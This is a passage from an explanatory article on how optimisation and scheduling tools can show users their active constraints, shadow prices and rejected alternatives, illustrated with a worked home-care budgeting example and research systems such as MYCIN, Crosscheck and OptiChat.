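# Showing users the constraints, trade-offs and rejected alternatives behind an automated choice

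## What does a system that decides under constraints do, and what can a user ask it?

Many programs that make plans for people work by optimisation. They take a set of rules that any acceptable plan must obey and a way of scoring plans, then look for the permitted plan with the best score. Hospitals use them to draw up staff rotas, delivery firms use them to choose routes, and a university can use them to lay out a student's courses term by term. The methods come from mathematical optimisation, which uses equations and inequalities; constraint programming, which uses logical rules over sets of options; and AI planning, which finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

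The person who receives the plan usually sees only the result. Researchers working on explanations for these tools try to also show which limits shaped the choice, what trade-offs the tool made, and why it rejected an alternative the person had in mind. It takes experiments with users to find out whether this information makes people better at catching a bad choice.

### The parts of a decision model

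Everything the tool chooses from sits in its decision model: the variables, the constraints and the objective.

Decision variables are the quantities the tool can set. A rota has one for each pairing of nurse and shift, equal to 1 if the nurse works that shift and 0 if not. A degree plan has one for each pairing of course and term. A delivery route has one for each pair of stops, which records whether the van drives straight from one to the other.

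A hard constraint is a rule that every permitted choice must satisfy. For example, a nurse must not work a night shift and then the next morning, a course must come after its prerequisites, and a van's load must stay within its capacity. A soft constraint is a preference that the tool may violate with a penalty to the score, such as a nurse's request for a free Sunday or a student's dislike of early lectures.

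The objective is the quantity the tool is designed to maximize or minimize, such as miles driven or terms until graduation. Often there are several objectives, and somebody has to give each one a weight, which is how much one unit of it counts in the total score.

The solver is the program that searches for the best choice the decision model allows. Scheduling twenty nurses over seven days with three shifts a day takes 420 yes-or-no variables, and the number of ways to set them has 127 digits. That is too many to check one by one, so solvers rule out whole groups of possible plans at a time.

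*Challenges of designing explanation tools for optimization systems* (Lerouge, 2021) describes software that schedules mobile workers. Each employee has a skill level, working hours and a location. Each task has a required skill, a duration, a location and a time window. The solver decides which tasks each employee does, in what order, and when each task starts, to maximise working time and minimise travelling time. The software's users are office planners with no training in optimisation, and they ask questions such as why Adam is not doing the plumbing job.

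### A weekly care plan

Take a much smaller tool, which plans a week of support for one person living at home. It sets two variables: x hours of home care and y hours of physiotherapy. An hour of home care earns 5 points and costs £20. An hour of physiotherapy earns 8 points and costs £40. The decision model is:

- maximise 5x + 8y
- budget: 20x + 40y ≤ 400
- staff hours: x + y ≤ 14
- physiotherapy cap: y ≤ 8
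- x and y not negative

On a graph with x across and y up, each limit is a straight line with the permitted plans on one side of it. The plans that satisfy all the limits fill a five-sided shape. The score changes at a steady rate along any straight line, so from any point in the shape you can move to an edge, and then along the edge to a corner, without lowering the score. At least one corner therefore scores as high as any other permitted plan, so comparing the corners is enough to find a best plan.

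| Home care (x) | Physiotherapy (y) | Cost | Staff hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | £280 | 14 | 70 |
| 8 | 6 | £400 | 14 | **88** |
| 4 | 8 | £400 | 12 | 84 |
| 0 | 8 | £320 | 8 | 64 |

The best plan is 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy, worth 88 points.

A plan with 14 hours of home care uses all the staff time and leaves £120 unspent. Swapping an hour of home care for an hour of physiotherapy gains 3 points and costs an extra £20, so the £120 pays for six swaps. The plan then has 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy, with no money left. Each further hour of physiotherapy means giving up two hours of home care, which loses 10 points and gains 8. The score therefore drops by 2 each time, reaching 84 at the cap.

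All the limits here are hard. Suppose the family adds a soft one, a preference for at least 10 hours of home care, and the tool deducts points for each missing hour. At 2 points an hour, the plan with 8 and 6 falls to 84, which still beats the best plan that meets the preference (10 and 4, worth 82). At 4 points an hour it falls to 80, and the tool switches to 10 and 4. The choice changes because someone set a different weight, although the person's needs are the same.

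### Written rules, untraceable results

A learned classifier, such as a program that sorts loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay, gets its behaviour from past examples. Training produces many fitted numbers, and in most modern classifiers nobody can read a reason from any single one. By contrast, a person writes every line of a decision model, and every variable stands for something in the world, so one would expect the model to need no explanation.

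Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), whose *OptiChat* system answers questions about optimisation models in ordinary language, point out that the specialists who build these models can read the formulation, but the people who use them often experience it as a black box. Users are least sure whether to trust a model when its plan departs from their own rules of thumb.

The result is hard to explain because it comes from the rules acting together. Without the staff limit, the care-plan tool buys 20 hours of home care and no physiotherapy, because home care earns more points per pound. With the staff limit but no budget, it chooses 6 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy, because physiotherapy earns more points per hour of staff time. With both limits, it chooses 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy. Even in this two-variable model, no single rule contains the figure of 6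 hours of physiotherapy, which comes from the point where the plan reaches both limits.

A good plan can look wrong when several rules interact. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, that have to move two pallets. In the fastest plan, Jerry carries both. Tom drives to a shelf where a pallet is waiting, then drives off without it. Anyone watching would ask why Tom didn't pick it up. Tom is going ahead to scan the shelves so that Jerry can unload without waiting, because a robot must scan a shelf before anyone can store a pallet on it, and a robot cannot scan while it is carrying. Both rules are simple, but even someone who knows them would find the plan hard to defend on the spot.

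Because the rules are written down, a tool can change one, run the solver again and report what happens, so its answers can come from the same model that made the choice. But those answers are only as good as the model. For example, if nobody has entered the physiotherapist's leave, the tool can correctly explain why the plan has 6 hours of physiotherapy, even though none will be available that week.

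### The questions people have

The daughter of the person receiving care might ask four questions about the plan with 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy, and each takes a different calculation to answer. She might ask what limited the choice, such as why physiotherapy stops at 6 hours when the cap is 8. She might ask why the tool didn't choose 4 and 8 instead. This is a why-not question, and the research literature calls the alternative she names the foil. If she still prefers 4 and 8, she might ask what would have to change for the tool to choose it. She might also ask how much home care the plan gives up to provide the physiotherapy.

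Chen and colleagues gathered questions from practitioners and arrived at a similar list. Some users only want to look something up, such as which aircraft fly a given route. Others ask how much profit depends on customer orders, what happens if a regulator cuts the emission limit by a tenth, or why the plan includes neither a boiler nor a furnace. Still others ask what to adjust when no plan satisfies all the rules. The list has no category for trade-offs between objectives, probably because the models they describe have a single objective.

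A good answer depends on why the user is asking. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, distinguish two reasons a user may be puzzled. Her picture of the problem may differ from the one in the model, with different preferences or a rule the model lacks. Or she may have the same picture but be unable to work out its consequences. In the second case, a good answer should settle the matter. In the first, the user may be right and the model wrong, so an answer that only persuades her to accept the plan would do harm. Users' questions also change over time. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers automated oil-well drilling, users first asked general questions to check that the model was sound, then asked about particular steps in particular plans once they trusted it.

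Questions about particular steps usually imply a contrast. Krarup and colleagues retell a story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel about the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that they were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers, but not why he robbed anything at all, which is presumably what the questioner wanted to know.

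The question "Why 6 hours of physiotherapy?" is ambiguous in the same way for the care plan. If the daughter means "rather than 8", the answer is that 8 hours of physiotherapy and 6 of home care would cost £440, which is over budget. If she means "rather than 5", the answer is that the plan with 9 hours of home care and 5 of physiotherapy is affordable but scores only 85. A complete answer for every possible contrast would amount to the whole model plus a proof that no plan scores above 88. The tool can use the contrast she has in mind to select the small part of that answer she needs.

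In a study by Krarup and colleagues, most of the questions people asked about automated plans were contrastive. The researchers showed 15 people with no background in planning three animated plans: a family crossing a river by boat, packages travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot placing objects on a grid. The participants rewatched each video and wrote down questions until they ran out. Of their 168 questions, 157 were why-questions, 6 began with "what" and 5 with "how". The researchers excluded six why-questions that had nothing to do with the plans and counted the other 151, or 90 per cent of the total, as contrastive questions about the plan.

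That 90 per cent should be read with care, because only 35 of the questions named another action that the participant had expected in place of the one in the plan. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why some action was there, and the researchers supplied the contrast by reading it as "rather than not". Their statistical test compares how often people wrote "why", "what" and "how", so it doesn't show whether people had an alternative in mind. It also treats the 168 questions as independent when they came from 15 people. For the second and third videos, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which favours "why". This can't be the main reason why-questions dominate, though, because 65 of the 67 questions about the first video were why-questions too. The study is decent evidence that people faced with a plan want reasons for its particular steps,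 but much weaker evidence that they will say what they would have preferred.

A tool therefore often has to find out which contrast the user has in mind. Lerouge uses a list of template questions for this. A user can ask why Adam is not doing the plumbing job instead of another task, straight after a certain task, or in addition to everything he already has. The last question still doesn't specify whether his other jobs must stay in their present order. In Lerouge's illustration, Adam would get home 30 minutes late if they had to, and 15 minutes late if he could rearrange them.

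### Where these questions come from

Programs that answer such questions are older than most of the research on explaining AI. MYCIN, which a team at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on serious infections, used several hundred if-then rules taken from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a physician could type WHY when the program requested information, or HOW to see where a conclusion came from. The paper also says an explanation facility should cover why the system failed to reach a decision. MYCIN explained such a failure by finding the rules that would have led to the decision and reporting what had blocked them. Lecture slides from MIT reproduce an exchange in which the user asks why the program did not conclude that an organism was Neisseria. One rule could have led to that conclusion, but it required a spherical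 organism, and MYCIN already had information that this one was not spherical.

MYCIN's choice of drugs comes even closer to the care plan. *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey's expanded version of a 1977 paper, treats it as an optimisation problem with two conflicting aims: to use the best drug for each likely organism, and to use as few drugs as possible. The physicians who supplied the criteria had not ranked them and were unsure how to resolve conflicts between them, so the programmers had to impose a ranking. Nearly fifty years ago, the program could already answer why-not questions about a named alternative. A user could ask why it had not suggested penicillin and learn that the organism was not definitely sensitive to it. If no rule had excluded the drug, the user could enter a complete prescription of their own, and the program would check it for contraindications and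 compare it with its first choice. Clancey also noticed that physicians tended to type short, unspecific questions like "Why ampicillin?", so the program had to infer what they were comparing the drug with.

In the 2000s the idea moved into everyday software. In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers report watching novice and expert programmers when their programs misbehaved, and 68 per cent of the programmers' questions were about why something didn't happen. The Whyline, a debugging tool from 2004, let programmers pick such questions from a menu. One programmer building a Pac-Man game expected the character to shrink when a ghost touched it, and asked why it didn't. The Whyline displayed the events that had prevented the shrinking. The character had eaten the big dot, which made it immune, so the program was behaving as she had written it. Viewers in the study by Krarup and colleagues mostly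 asked about things that did happen, probably because a programmer has a definite idea of what should have occurred, while someone watching an unfamiliar plan may have none.

Two years later, Myers, Weitzman and colleagues built the same kind of menu into a text editor, which they described in *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces*. Their examples of mysterious behaviour include a word processor that corrects "teh" to "the" but leaves "nto" alone. An endless number of things do not happen, and any tool that offers why-not questions has this problem. Their menu listed only those a user might have expected, and for automatic features like spelling correction, the editor's programmers had to choose them in advance.

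## Which limits shaped the choice, and by how much?

When the daughter asks why physiotherapy stops at 6 hours, the simplest answer is a list of the limits the plan has reached, which are called active constraints. The plan with 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy uses up both the budget and the staff hours, so those two limits are active. The physiotherapy cap isn't active, because the plan stays 2 hours below it. Those 2 unused hours are called the cap's slack.

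Even this short list can correct the mistaken belief that the cap caused the 6 hours, which might lead someone to ask the service to raise the cap when that would change nothing. But the family can't tell from the list whether to look for more money or more staff time.

### What one more unit is worth

A shadow price is the change in the best score per small unit by which a limit is loosened. Let a be the price of a pound of budget and b the price of a staff hour. An hour of home care uses £20 and one staff hour, so it takes up 20a + b points' worth of scarce resources. At the best plan that must equal the 5 points the hour earns. If it earned more, the tool could raise the score by moving resources into home care, and if it earned less, by moving them out. The same reasoning holds for physiotherapy, which gives two equations:

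- 20a + b = 5
- 40a + b = 8

The cap has slack, so changing it slightly wouldn't change the result, and it doesn't appear in the equations. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 20a = 3, so a is 0.15 points per pound and b is 2 points per staff hour.

Solving the model again confirms both figures. With a budget of £410, the best plan is 7.5 hours of home care and 6.5 of physiotherapy, worth 89.5 points. With 15 staff hours, the best plan is 10 hours of home care and 5 of physiotherapy, worth 90 points.

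The extra staff hour reduced physiotherapy from 6 hours to 5, because it let the tool swap one hour of physiotherapy for two of home care at the same cost, which gains 2 points. A daughter who wanted more physiotherapy and persuaded the agency to provide more staff time would end up with less physiotherapy. The price measures only the change in score, so a tool that shows prices should also show how the plan would change.

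An extra staff hour adds 2 points and an extra pound adds 0.15, but the difference doesn't show that staff time matters more than money, because a pound is a small unit. Another £20 would add 3 points. The two limits are easier to compare in pounds, where an extra staff hour is worth about £13.33 of budget. Paying a £10 surcharge from the care budget for that hour would therefore raise the score to 88.5, while a £15 surcharge would lower it to 87.75.

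Most solvers produce these prices as a by-product of solving a linear model (one whose score and limits are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers). The *OptiChat* system of Chen and colleagues looks them up when a user asks how sensitive a result is. In one of their examples, profit falls by $86.30 for each one-unit drop in customer orders.

### Where the figures stop holding

The figure of 0.15 points per pound comes from replacing home care with physiotherapy, which adds 3 points for every extra £20. It applies only to budgets between £280 and £440, because the swaps start at £280, which pays for 14 hours of home care, and end at £440, where physiotherapy reaches its cap. The figures for the other limits also apply only within certain ranges.

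| Limit | Current value | Slack | Shadow price | Range where the price holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £400 | none | 0.15 points per pound | £280 to £440 |
| Staff hours | 14 | none | 2 points per hour | 12 to 20 hours |
| Physiotherapy cap | 8 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 6 hours and above |

At £500, adding 0.15 points for each of the extra £100 predicts a score of 103, but the true best is 94 because the last £60 adds nothing. At £200, the same method predicts 58, but the true best is 50. In a linear model, using a shadow price outside its range always makes the predicted score too high, because each further unit of a limit adds the same as the one before or less. The shadow price therefore overstates what the family would gain from a looser limit and understates what they would lose from a tighter one.

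The ranges also apply only when one limit changes at a time. A budget of £440 and a staff limit of 13 hours are each within range, and using both prices together gives a predicted score of 92 points. The highest achievable score is 89, because the physiotherapy cap starts to restrict the choice when both limits change.

At a budget of exactly £440, more than one set of prices is correct. The best plan is 6 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy, and all three limits are active. Two lines are enough to fix a corner on a graph, so the third is surplus, and the prices depend on which two the solver uses. If it uses the budget and the staff limit, the prices are 0.15 per pound, 2 per staff hour and zero for the cap. If it uses the staff limit and the cap, they are zero per pound, 5 per staff hour and 3 per hour of cap. Both sets are mathematically correct, but a user who saw only one would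 think the limit with a zero price was irrelevant.

This happens because loosening a limit and tightening it now have different effects. An extra pound adds no points, while one pound less removes 0.15. An extra staff hour adds 2 points, while one hour less removes 5. Raising the cap by an hour adds nothing, while lowering it by an hour removes 3. The correct values for loosening are therefore 0, 2 and 0, and neither set contains all three. To find them, a tool has to solve the model again with each limit loosened slightly in turn.

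Chen and colleagues also solve the model again whenever a user asks about a large change. *OptiChat* doesn't give a shadow price for a number inside a rule, such as the £40 an hour for physiotherapy, and suggests testing a specific new value instead. This is cautious, because the budget's shadow price can still give a rough answer. An extra £1 an hour for 6 hours takes £6 from the budget, for an estimated loss of 0.9 points. Solving the care plan again gives a loss of 0.86.

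### When hours come in blocks

Suppose the physiotherapist only works in blocks of 4 hours, so the plan can include 0, 4 or 8 hours of physiotherapy. The best plan is now 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy, worth 84 points. It costs £400 and uses 12 staff hours, leaving 2 unused. The active constraints are the budget and the cap, so a tool that listed only active constraints would leave out the staff limit.

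The chosen plan leaves 2 staff hours unused, but the staff limit still affected the choice. Raising the limit by one hour, to 15, would make the best plan 11 hours of home care and 4 of physiotherapy, worth 87 points. The chosen plan also reaches the cap, but loosening the cap would gain nothing because the next block would take physiotherapy to 12 hours and £480.

This can't happen in the original version. If a better plan lay beyond a limit that had slack, the tool could move part of the way towards it and score more without breaking the limit. The plan halfway between the two above has 7.5 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy. It satisfies every limit in the original version and scores 85.5. The blocks rule it out, so the tool has to jump from one plan to the other or stay where it is.

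A solver can still produce prices by treating the hours as divisible, but those prices apply to the plan with 8 and 6, which is no longer allowed. They put the gain from a staff hour at 2 points and from £10 at 1.5, but the actual gains are 3 and 2.5. *OptiChat* tells users that it can't offer sensitivities for models with whole-number choices, and asks them to name a change so that it can solve the model again. The problem affects most scheduling tools, because a rota consists almost entirely of yes-or-no choices.

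### Penalties, rule by rule

Many rota and routing tools have mostly soft constraints, so their users want to know which preferences a plan violates and how much each violation lowers its score. Timefold's *Understanding the score*, part of the documentation for a commercial scheduling solver, describes how to split a total score by rule, then by each case in which the rule applied. In its example, a set of delivery routes scores −10,343, all from the rule that minimises travel time. Vehicle 1's 2,335 seconds of driving contribute −2,335 to that total. A sample rota in Timefold's *Score analysis* has a penalty of 960 for shifts at times when employees would rather not work, half of it from a single shift by a named employee.

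The tool can also add up penalties by item. OptaPlanner's *Visualize the score and the constraints* (2017), which describes an earlier solver, colours each lecture in a school timetable according to the penalties it contributes to. The history courses stand out, which suggests that the school may need another history teacher. But one penalty can belong to several items. Three lectures in the example share one penalty point because two of them are in a different room from the third, so adding up the lectures' figures would count that point three times.

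If the care plan loses 2 points for each hour of home care below the 10 the family prefers, its 84 points break down into 40 for home care, 48 for physiotherapy and −4 for the two missing hours. This breakdown is quick to calculate because the tool only has to score the plan, not search for a better one. It also works for a plan someone wrote by hand.

The breakdown can mislead anyone who reads it as a list of what influenced the choice. At 4 points an hour, the tool switches to the plan with 10 and 4, which satisfies the preference, so the breakdown shows a penalty of zero. But the preference is the only reason for the switch, which lowers care by 6 points. A satisfied rule adds no penalty even when it changes the choice, so the tool has to solve the model again without the rule to find its influence.

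A plan may also violate a preference because the solver stopped searching too early, even though the rules allowed a better plan. Timefold warns that its solver may return a local optimum, a plan that beats every plan close to it but isn't the best overall, so a planner's manual change can improve the score. The score breakdown looks the same whether or not the violation was avoidable.

### Why an activity is missing from the rover's schedule

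The scheduler for NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, takes the day's activities in order of priority, puts each one in a time slot and never moves it again. It doesn't search for the best plan, because the rover's computer is too slow to reconsider earlier decisions. The version on the ground works the same way so that planners can predict what the rover will do. If an activity doesn't fit, the scheduler leaves it out. This method produces no shadow prices, but the science planners, who treat every activity as mandatory, want to know what kept an activity out.

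*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that explains why an activity was left out of the plan. It begins by finding the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity no longer fits. Suppose the activity was fortieth in line. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with the activity in twentieth place. If it fits there, something between the twentieth and fortieth places is in the way, so Crosscheck tries the thirtieth, and it keeps halving the interval until it finds where the activity stops fitting. It ignores some requirements until the activities that could satisfy them are in the plan. For example, an activity that needs the drill stowed shouldn't count as blocked before the scheduler has reached the activity that stows it.

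Crosscheck then works out when each type of constraint would let the activity run. The activity may have an allowed window, have to follow another activity, or need an arm that is already in use. If no time satisfies every constraint, Crosscheck checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three. It reports the smallest groups with no time in common, called minimal conflicts. On realistic plans, these groups never had more than three constraints. A planner might learn that an activity's window doesn't overlap with the times when radio communication allows the activity. The communication times are hard to change, but the planner can widen the window.

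If an activity had suitable times but still wasn't scheduled, each possible start time would have drained the rover's battery below its minimum, exceeded the peak power limit, left the rover too little sleep, or needed a heater outside its permitted hours. Crosscheck lists every reason that came up.

An energy shortage is harder to explain because many earlier activities contribute to it. Crosscheck therefore lists everything that consumed energy before a given time, largest first. In the example from Agrawal and colleagues, the top two entries are heating the wheels' drive system (about 232 watt-hours) and heating the arm (about 162). No scientist requested either, because the scheduler adds heating automatically. The 2020 version also listed activities from before the battery was last full, even though they did not contribute to the shortage. For peak power, Crosscheck lists only what is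 running at that moment.

Crosscheck's answers apply only to the order in which the scheduler worked. The scheduler might have fitted the activity in if it had worked in a different order, so "blocked by the arm" doesn't mean that no schedule could include it.

The evidence that this helps planners comes from the developers, Agrawal and colleagues, who held weekly test sessions with the planners. They report that the planners could usually see what to change just by reading Crosscheck's notes. Some terms were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background, and users had to know that the scheduler works in priority order to understand everything on the screen. The developers expected new users to need in-depth training. They don't report how often planners found the right fix, or how the planners would have done without the tool.

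The mission kept using Crosscheck. The ground scheduler and Crosscheck were part of daily operations soon after landing, according to Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*. The rover has mainly scheduled its own activities since October 2023, but Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, still list Crosscheck among the ground tools, for catching failures before a plan goes to Mars. They add that the rover's actual schedule can differ greatly from the ground schedule, and Crosscheck explains only the ground schedule. By 25 September 2025 the rover's planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, according to Chien (2025) in *Trusted AI on Mars*. That is a strong record for the planner, but it is little evidence of how much the explanations contributed.

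### The size of a repair

With Crosscheck, at least in 2020, planners had to work out the repair themselves. In *Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem*, Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built to propose schedule repairs at an aircraft factory, where planners assign teams to jobs such as moving parts between hangars. An eight-hour shift averages about 68 jobs, and a storm or a broken truck can make the day's plan impossible. The tool shows a small set of jobs that the remaining teams can't all cover, then offers several repaired schedules. Each comes with a count of the jobs it drops, gives to another team or moves to another time.

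These counts work much like shadow prices, but in units planners already use. The researchers tested the method on thousands of simulated disruptions, using settings chosen with real planners. When the tool could only drop jobs or release them from having to share a team, it dropped about 6 on average. When it could also change start times, it dropped about 1. When it prioritized keeping jobs with their original teams, it reassigned about 8 and changed the times of 23. When it prioritized keeping the original times, it reassigned 23 and changed the times of 18.

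A planner would be wrong to read the last figure, 18, as the smallest possible disruption. The solver had 5 seconds for each goal, and it could prove in only 60 per cent of cases that it had changed as few start times as possible. Given the easier goal of minimising the total delay or advance, it changed fewer start times, about 17. A penalty in a rota may likewise be there only because the search stopped early. The study measured computing time and the size of the repairs, but didn't test whether planners made better decisions with them.

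### Why today's settings differ from yesterday's

People who run an industrial process often want to know why a recommended setting has changed. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) study a machine that crushes ore between two rollers. An optimiser chooses the pressure and roller speed to get as close as possible to targets for tonnes per hour and fineness. In one scenario, whose figures they altered for confidentiality, the recommended pressure falls from 125 to 122 bar. The operator's decision to accept a slightly coarser product accounts for a drop of 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore accounts for a rise of 0.5 bar.

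To split the change like this, the method needs to know how far the best setting moves when an input changes a little. The optimiser minimises a loss L, which grows as the output misses its targets. At the best setting p\*, the slope of L with respect to p is zero. If an input s changes, p\* has to move so that the slope stays at zero. For one setting and one input, this gives

dp\*/ds = −(∂²L/∂p∂s) ÷ (∂²L/∂p²)

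The numerator measures how much the input changes the slope of the loss at the current setting, and the denominator measures how sharply the loss curves. The best setting moves further when the change in slope is larger, and less when the curve is sharper. The method goes from yesterday's inputs to today's in a few steps and multiplies each input's change by its average sensitivity over those steps. This gives each input a share of the change in the setting, and the shares approximately add up to the whole change.

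The usual alternative, KernelSHAP, runs the optimiser repeatedly with different mixtures of old and new inputs. Darm and colleagues compared the two methods on 72 pairs of situations and found almost identical shares, with correlations above 0.99 for nearly all the single-number inputs. They report that the new method took about 8 seconds and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples took 363, a speedup of more than 40 times. They also say that about 100 samples are enough for stable results. KernelSHAP takes 38 seconds with that many, so the new method is then about five times faster. Three experts gave informal feedback, much of it about wording, and found the explanations helpful and accurate.

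Darm and colleagues' method only works when no limit is active. In all the scenarios they tested, the best pressure and speed lay inside the machine's operating bounds, and they leave active limits to future work. The care plan shows why active limits are harder to handle. At a budget of £400, each extra pound adds 0.05 hours of physiotherapy. Raising the budget to £500 adds 2 hours rather than the 5 expected at this rate, because the cap replaces the budget as the active limit at £440.

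## What happens when a user asks "why not this instead?"

A tool can answer most why-not questions by solving its model again, as it does when a shadow price no longer holds. For example, the daughter might ask, "Why not 8 hours of physiotherapy?"

1. The tool turns her question into an extra constraint, y = 8, and leaves the rest of the model alone.
2. It solves the model again. Eight hours of physiotherapy cost £320, which leaves £80 for home care, enough for 4 hours. The new best plan has 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy, and scores 84.
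3. It compares the two plans. The 2 extra hours of physiotherapy cost 4 hours of home care and 4 points.

The daughter named only one feature of the plan she wanted and the solver chose the rest, which makes the comparison fair. A plan with 8 hours of physiotherapy and no home care also has what she asked for, but it scores only 64, so using it for the comparison would make her request seem to lower the score six times as much as it does.

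### Requiring and forbidding

The constraint y = 8 requires something that the original plan lacks. Other questions need a constraint that forbids something the plan contains. If the daughter asks why her mother needs physiotherapy at all, the tool adds y = 0. The best plan is then 14 hours of home care, which scores 70, so leaving out physiotherapy lowers the score by 18 points.

Some questions need both kinds. Suppose the plan also named the carers, and the daughter asked why Maria was coming on Monday rather than Joan. The tool would have to forbid Maria and require Joan. If it only required Joan, the solver could send both of them, and if it only forbade Maria, the solver could send somebody else.

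### What the tool should report

The new plan may score as well as the original. For example, if an hour of physiotherapy earned 10 points instead of 8, the plan with 8 and 6 and the plan with 4 and 8 would both score 100. The tool should then report the tie and let the family choose, rather than invent a reason to prefer its own plan.

More often the new plan is possible but scores worse, as it does here. The tool should report the change in hours as well as in points, because the 4 lost points depend on weights that somebody chose and the family may disagree with. If they see the hours, they can judge for themselves whether 2 hours of physiotherapy are worth 4 hours of home care.

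Sometimes no plan satisfies the extra constraint. If the daughter asks for 10 hours of physiotherapy, the 8-hour cap rules it out. The tool should display a message that the rules it was given allow no such plan, and then list the rules responsible. Identifying those rules takes a separate calculation.

### Why Tom left the pallet behind

Krarup and colleagues apply the same procedure to AI planning. A planning model describes the available actions, what each one requires and changes, and the goal. It has no single variable like y to fix, so the researchers encode the user's question by changing the actions and the goal.

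To require an action, the method adds a marker that the action switches on and makes "the marker is on" part of the goal. To forbid an action, it starts with a marker switched on, has the action switch it off, and requires it to be on at the end. To keep an action within certain hours, it adds a condition that holds only during those hours. The result is an ordinary planning problem, so the original planning program can solve it unmodified. A separate program then checks the new plan against the original model.

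In one example, the warehouse robots Tom and Jerry have a plan that takes 20 minutes. If a user asks why Tom doesn't load the pallet he leaves behind, the tool makes a new plan in which Tom has to load it at some point. That plan takes 23.5 minutes.

A user might also ask why Tom drives to another shelf after finishing his work. Forbidding that trip also produces a plan of 23.5 minutes. Tom is standing where Jerry needs to deliver the second pallet, and if Tom can't move to the other shelf, he has to go back and deliver the pallet himself. The tool shows the two plans side by side, with colours marking the actions it has added, removed or moved, but the user has to work out the reason from these differences because the tool doesn't state it.

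She can then ask another question, starting from the original model or from any of the restricted ones. This lets her build up several constraints or back out of a line of questioning that leads nowhere. It also helps with questions that the tool can't express directly. For example, the tool has no constraint for the time between two actions, so she can't ask directly why a pallet takes so long to reach its shelf, but she can narrow the permitted times for loading and unloading until the two are closer together. She may end up accepting the original plan, one of the new ones, or none of them, and the tool can't detect which.

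### How long the answers take

Krarup and colleagues tested the method with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 standard planning problems, which involved space-station crews, depots and lifts. On every problem, the median question added less than 4 seconds to the time the planner needed to find its first plan. Both extremes came from one depot problem, where one question added 117 seconds and another saved 245. An extra constraint can save time by ruling out unpromising plans early in the search.

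These medians make the method look faster than it is. They leave out 86 questions for which the planner found no plan within the time limit (3 minutes for most problems). They also measure the time to the first plan, which may be a poor one to compare with the original.

Questions that forbid an action failed most often, with no plan found for 30 out of 120. Viewers of the animated plans also asked this type of question more than any other. Some of the 30 may have had no possible plan, since one of the crew plans contained only 12 actions, some of which may have been essential. But the planner hadn't proved that any of the 30 was impossible. In this position, a tool should say that it found no plan in the time available, not that none exists.

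To test follow-up questions, the researchers added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. With all 12 added, the planner could still solve 20 of the problems within 5 minutes. When it failed, the cause was usually one difficult constraint rather than the number of constraints.

### Keeping the new plan close to the old one

When a solver looks for a new plan, it can change anything that doesn't lower the score, including things the user didn't ask about. In another of the warehouse examples, the user asks why Tom gets a shelf ready 8 minutes into the plan rather than at least 8 minutes later. The new plan takes 7.5 minutes longer because Tom is then in Jerry's way. Jerry also spends the first minute getting a different shelf ready, which neither robot ever uses. Someone comparing the plans could easily think this was related to the delay.

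The problem is likely to be worse in a large rota, where many plans have the same score. A question about one nurse's Sunday could produce a rota with dozens of other shifts reassigned for no reason.

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, reduce such differences by penalising them. Their method, CMAoE, requires the feature the user asked about and then maximises

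α × (quality of the new plan) − β × (number of changes from the old plan)

The weights α and β determine which part takes priority. The researchers want the new plan to stay close to the old one so that it is realistic and the explanation is short. Staying close also removes many differences unrelated to the question.

In one example, several people share a storage space, and Alice asks why her bed was left out. The tool requires Alice's bed to be included and solves the problem again. The only other change is that Bob's bed has to come out. Bob values his bed at 4 and Alice values hers at 2, so the swap would reduce the total value by 2. The tool can report only this net loss, or it can also list what each person gains and loses.

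The order of priorities can change the answer. Suppose the daughter asks why the care plan doesn't have 5 hours of physiotherapy. If the system prioritises the score, the new plan has 9 hours of home care and 5 of physiotherapy, and scores 85, which is 3 points lower than before. If it prioritises keeping changes small, home care stays at 8 hours. The plan then scores 80, which is 8 points lower than before, and leaves £40 and one staff hour unused. Five of those 8 points are lost only because home care stays the same, which the daughter never asked for.

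Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two orders on 100 questions in each of four settings: shared storage, task allocation, wedding seating and vehicle routing. They conclude that the results usually differ little, but their counts don't support this. The two orders came within 30 per cent of each other on both loss of quality and number of changes for only 189 of the 400 questions, including 33 of the 100 on vehicle routing. A tool that reports how much quality an alternative would lose should therefore rank plans by quality first and use the number of changes to break ties.

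Answering a question usually took no more than ten times as long as solving the original problem, and often less for seating and routing. The method assumes that the alternative is possible, so it cannot answer a user who asks for something the rules exclude.

### Answers for an office planner

Planners who schedule mobile workers need answers about employees and tasks rather than variables. *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations for the workforce scheduling and routing* (Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues, 2024) provides 16 templates for questions such as why Ellen isn't doing task 27 straight after task 17. Templates limit what people can ask, but they avoid the errors that a program, such as a language model, can make when interpreting free text.

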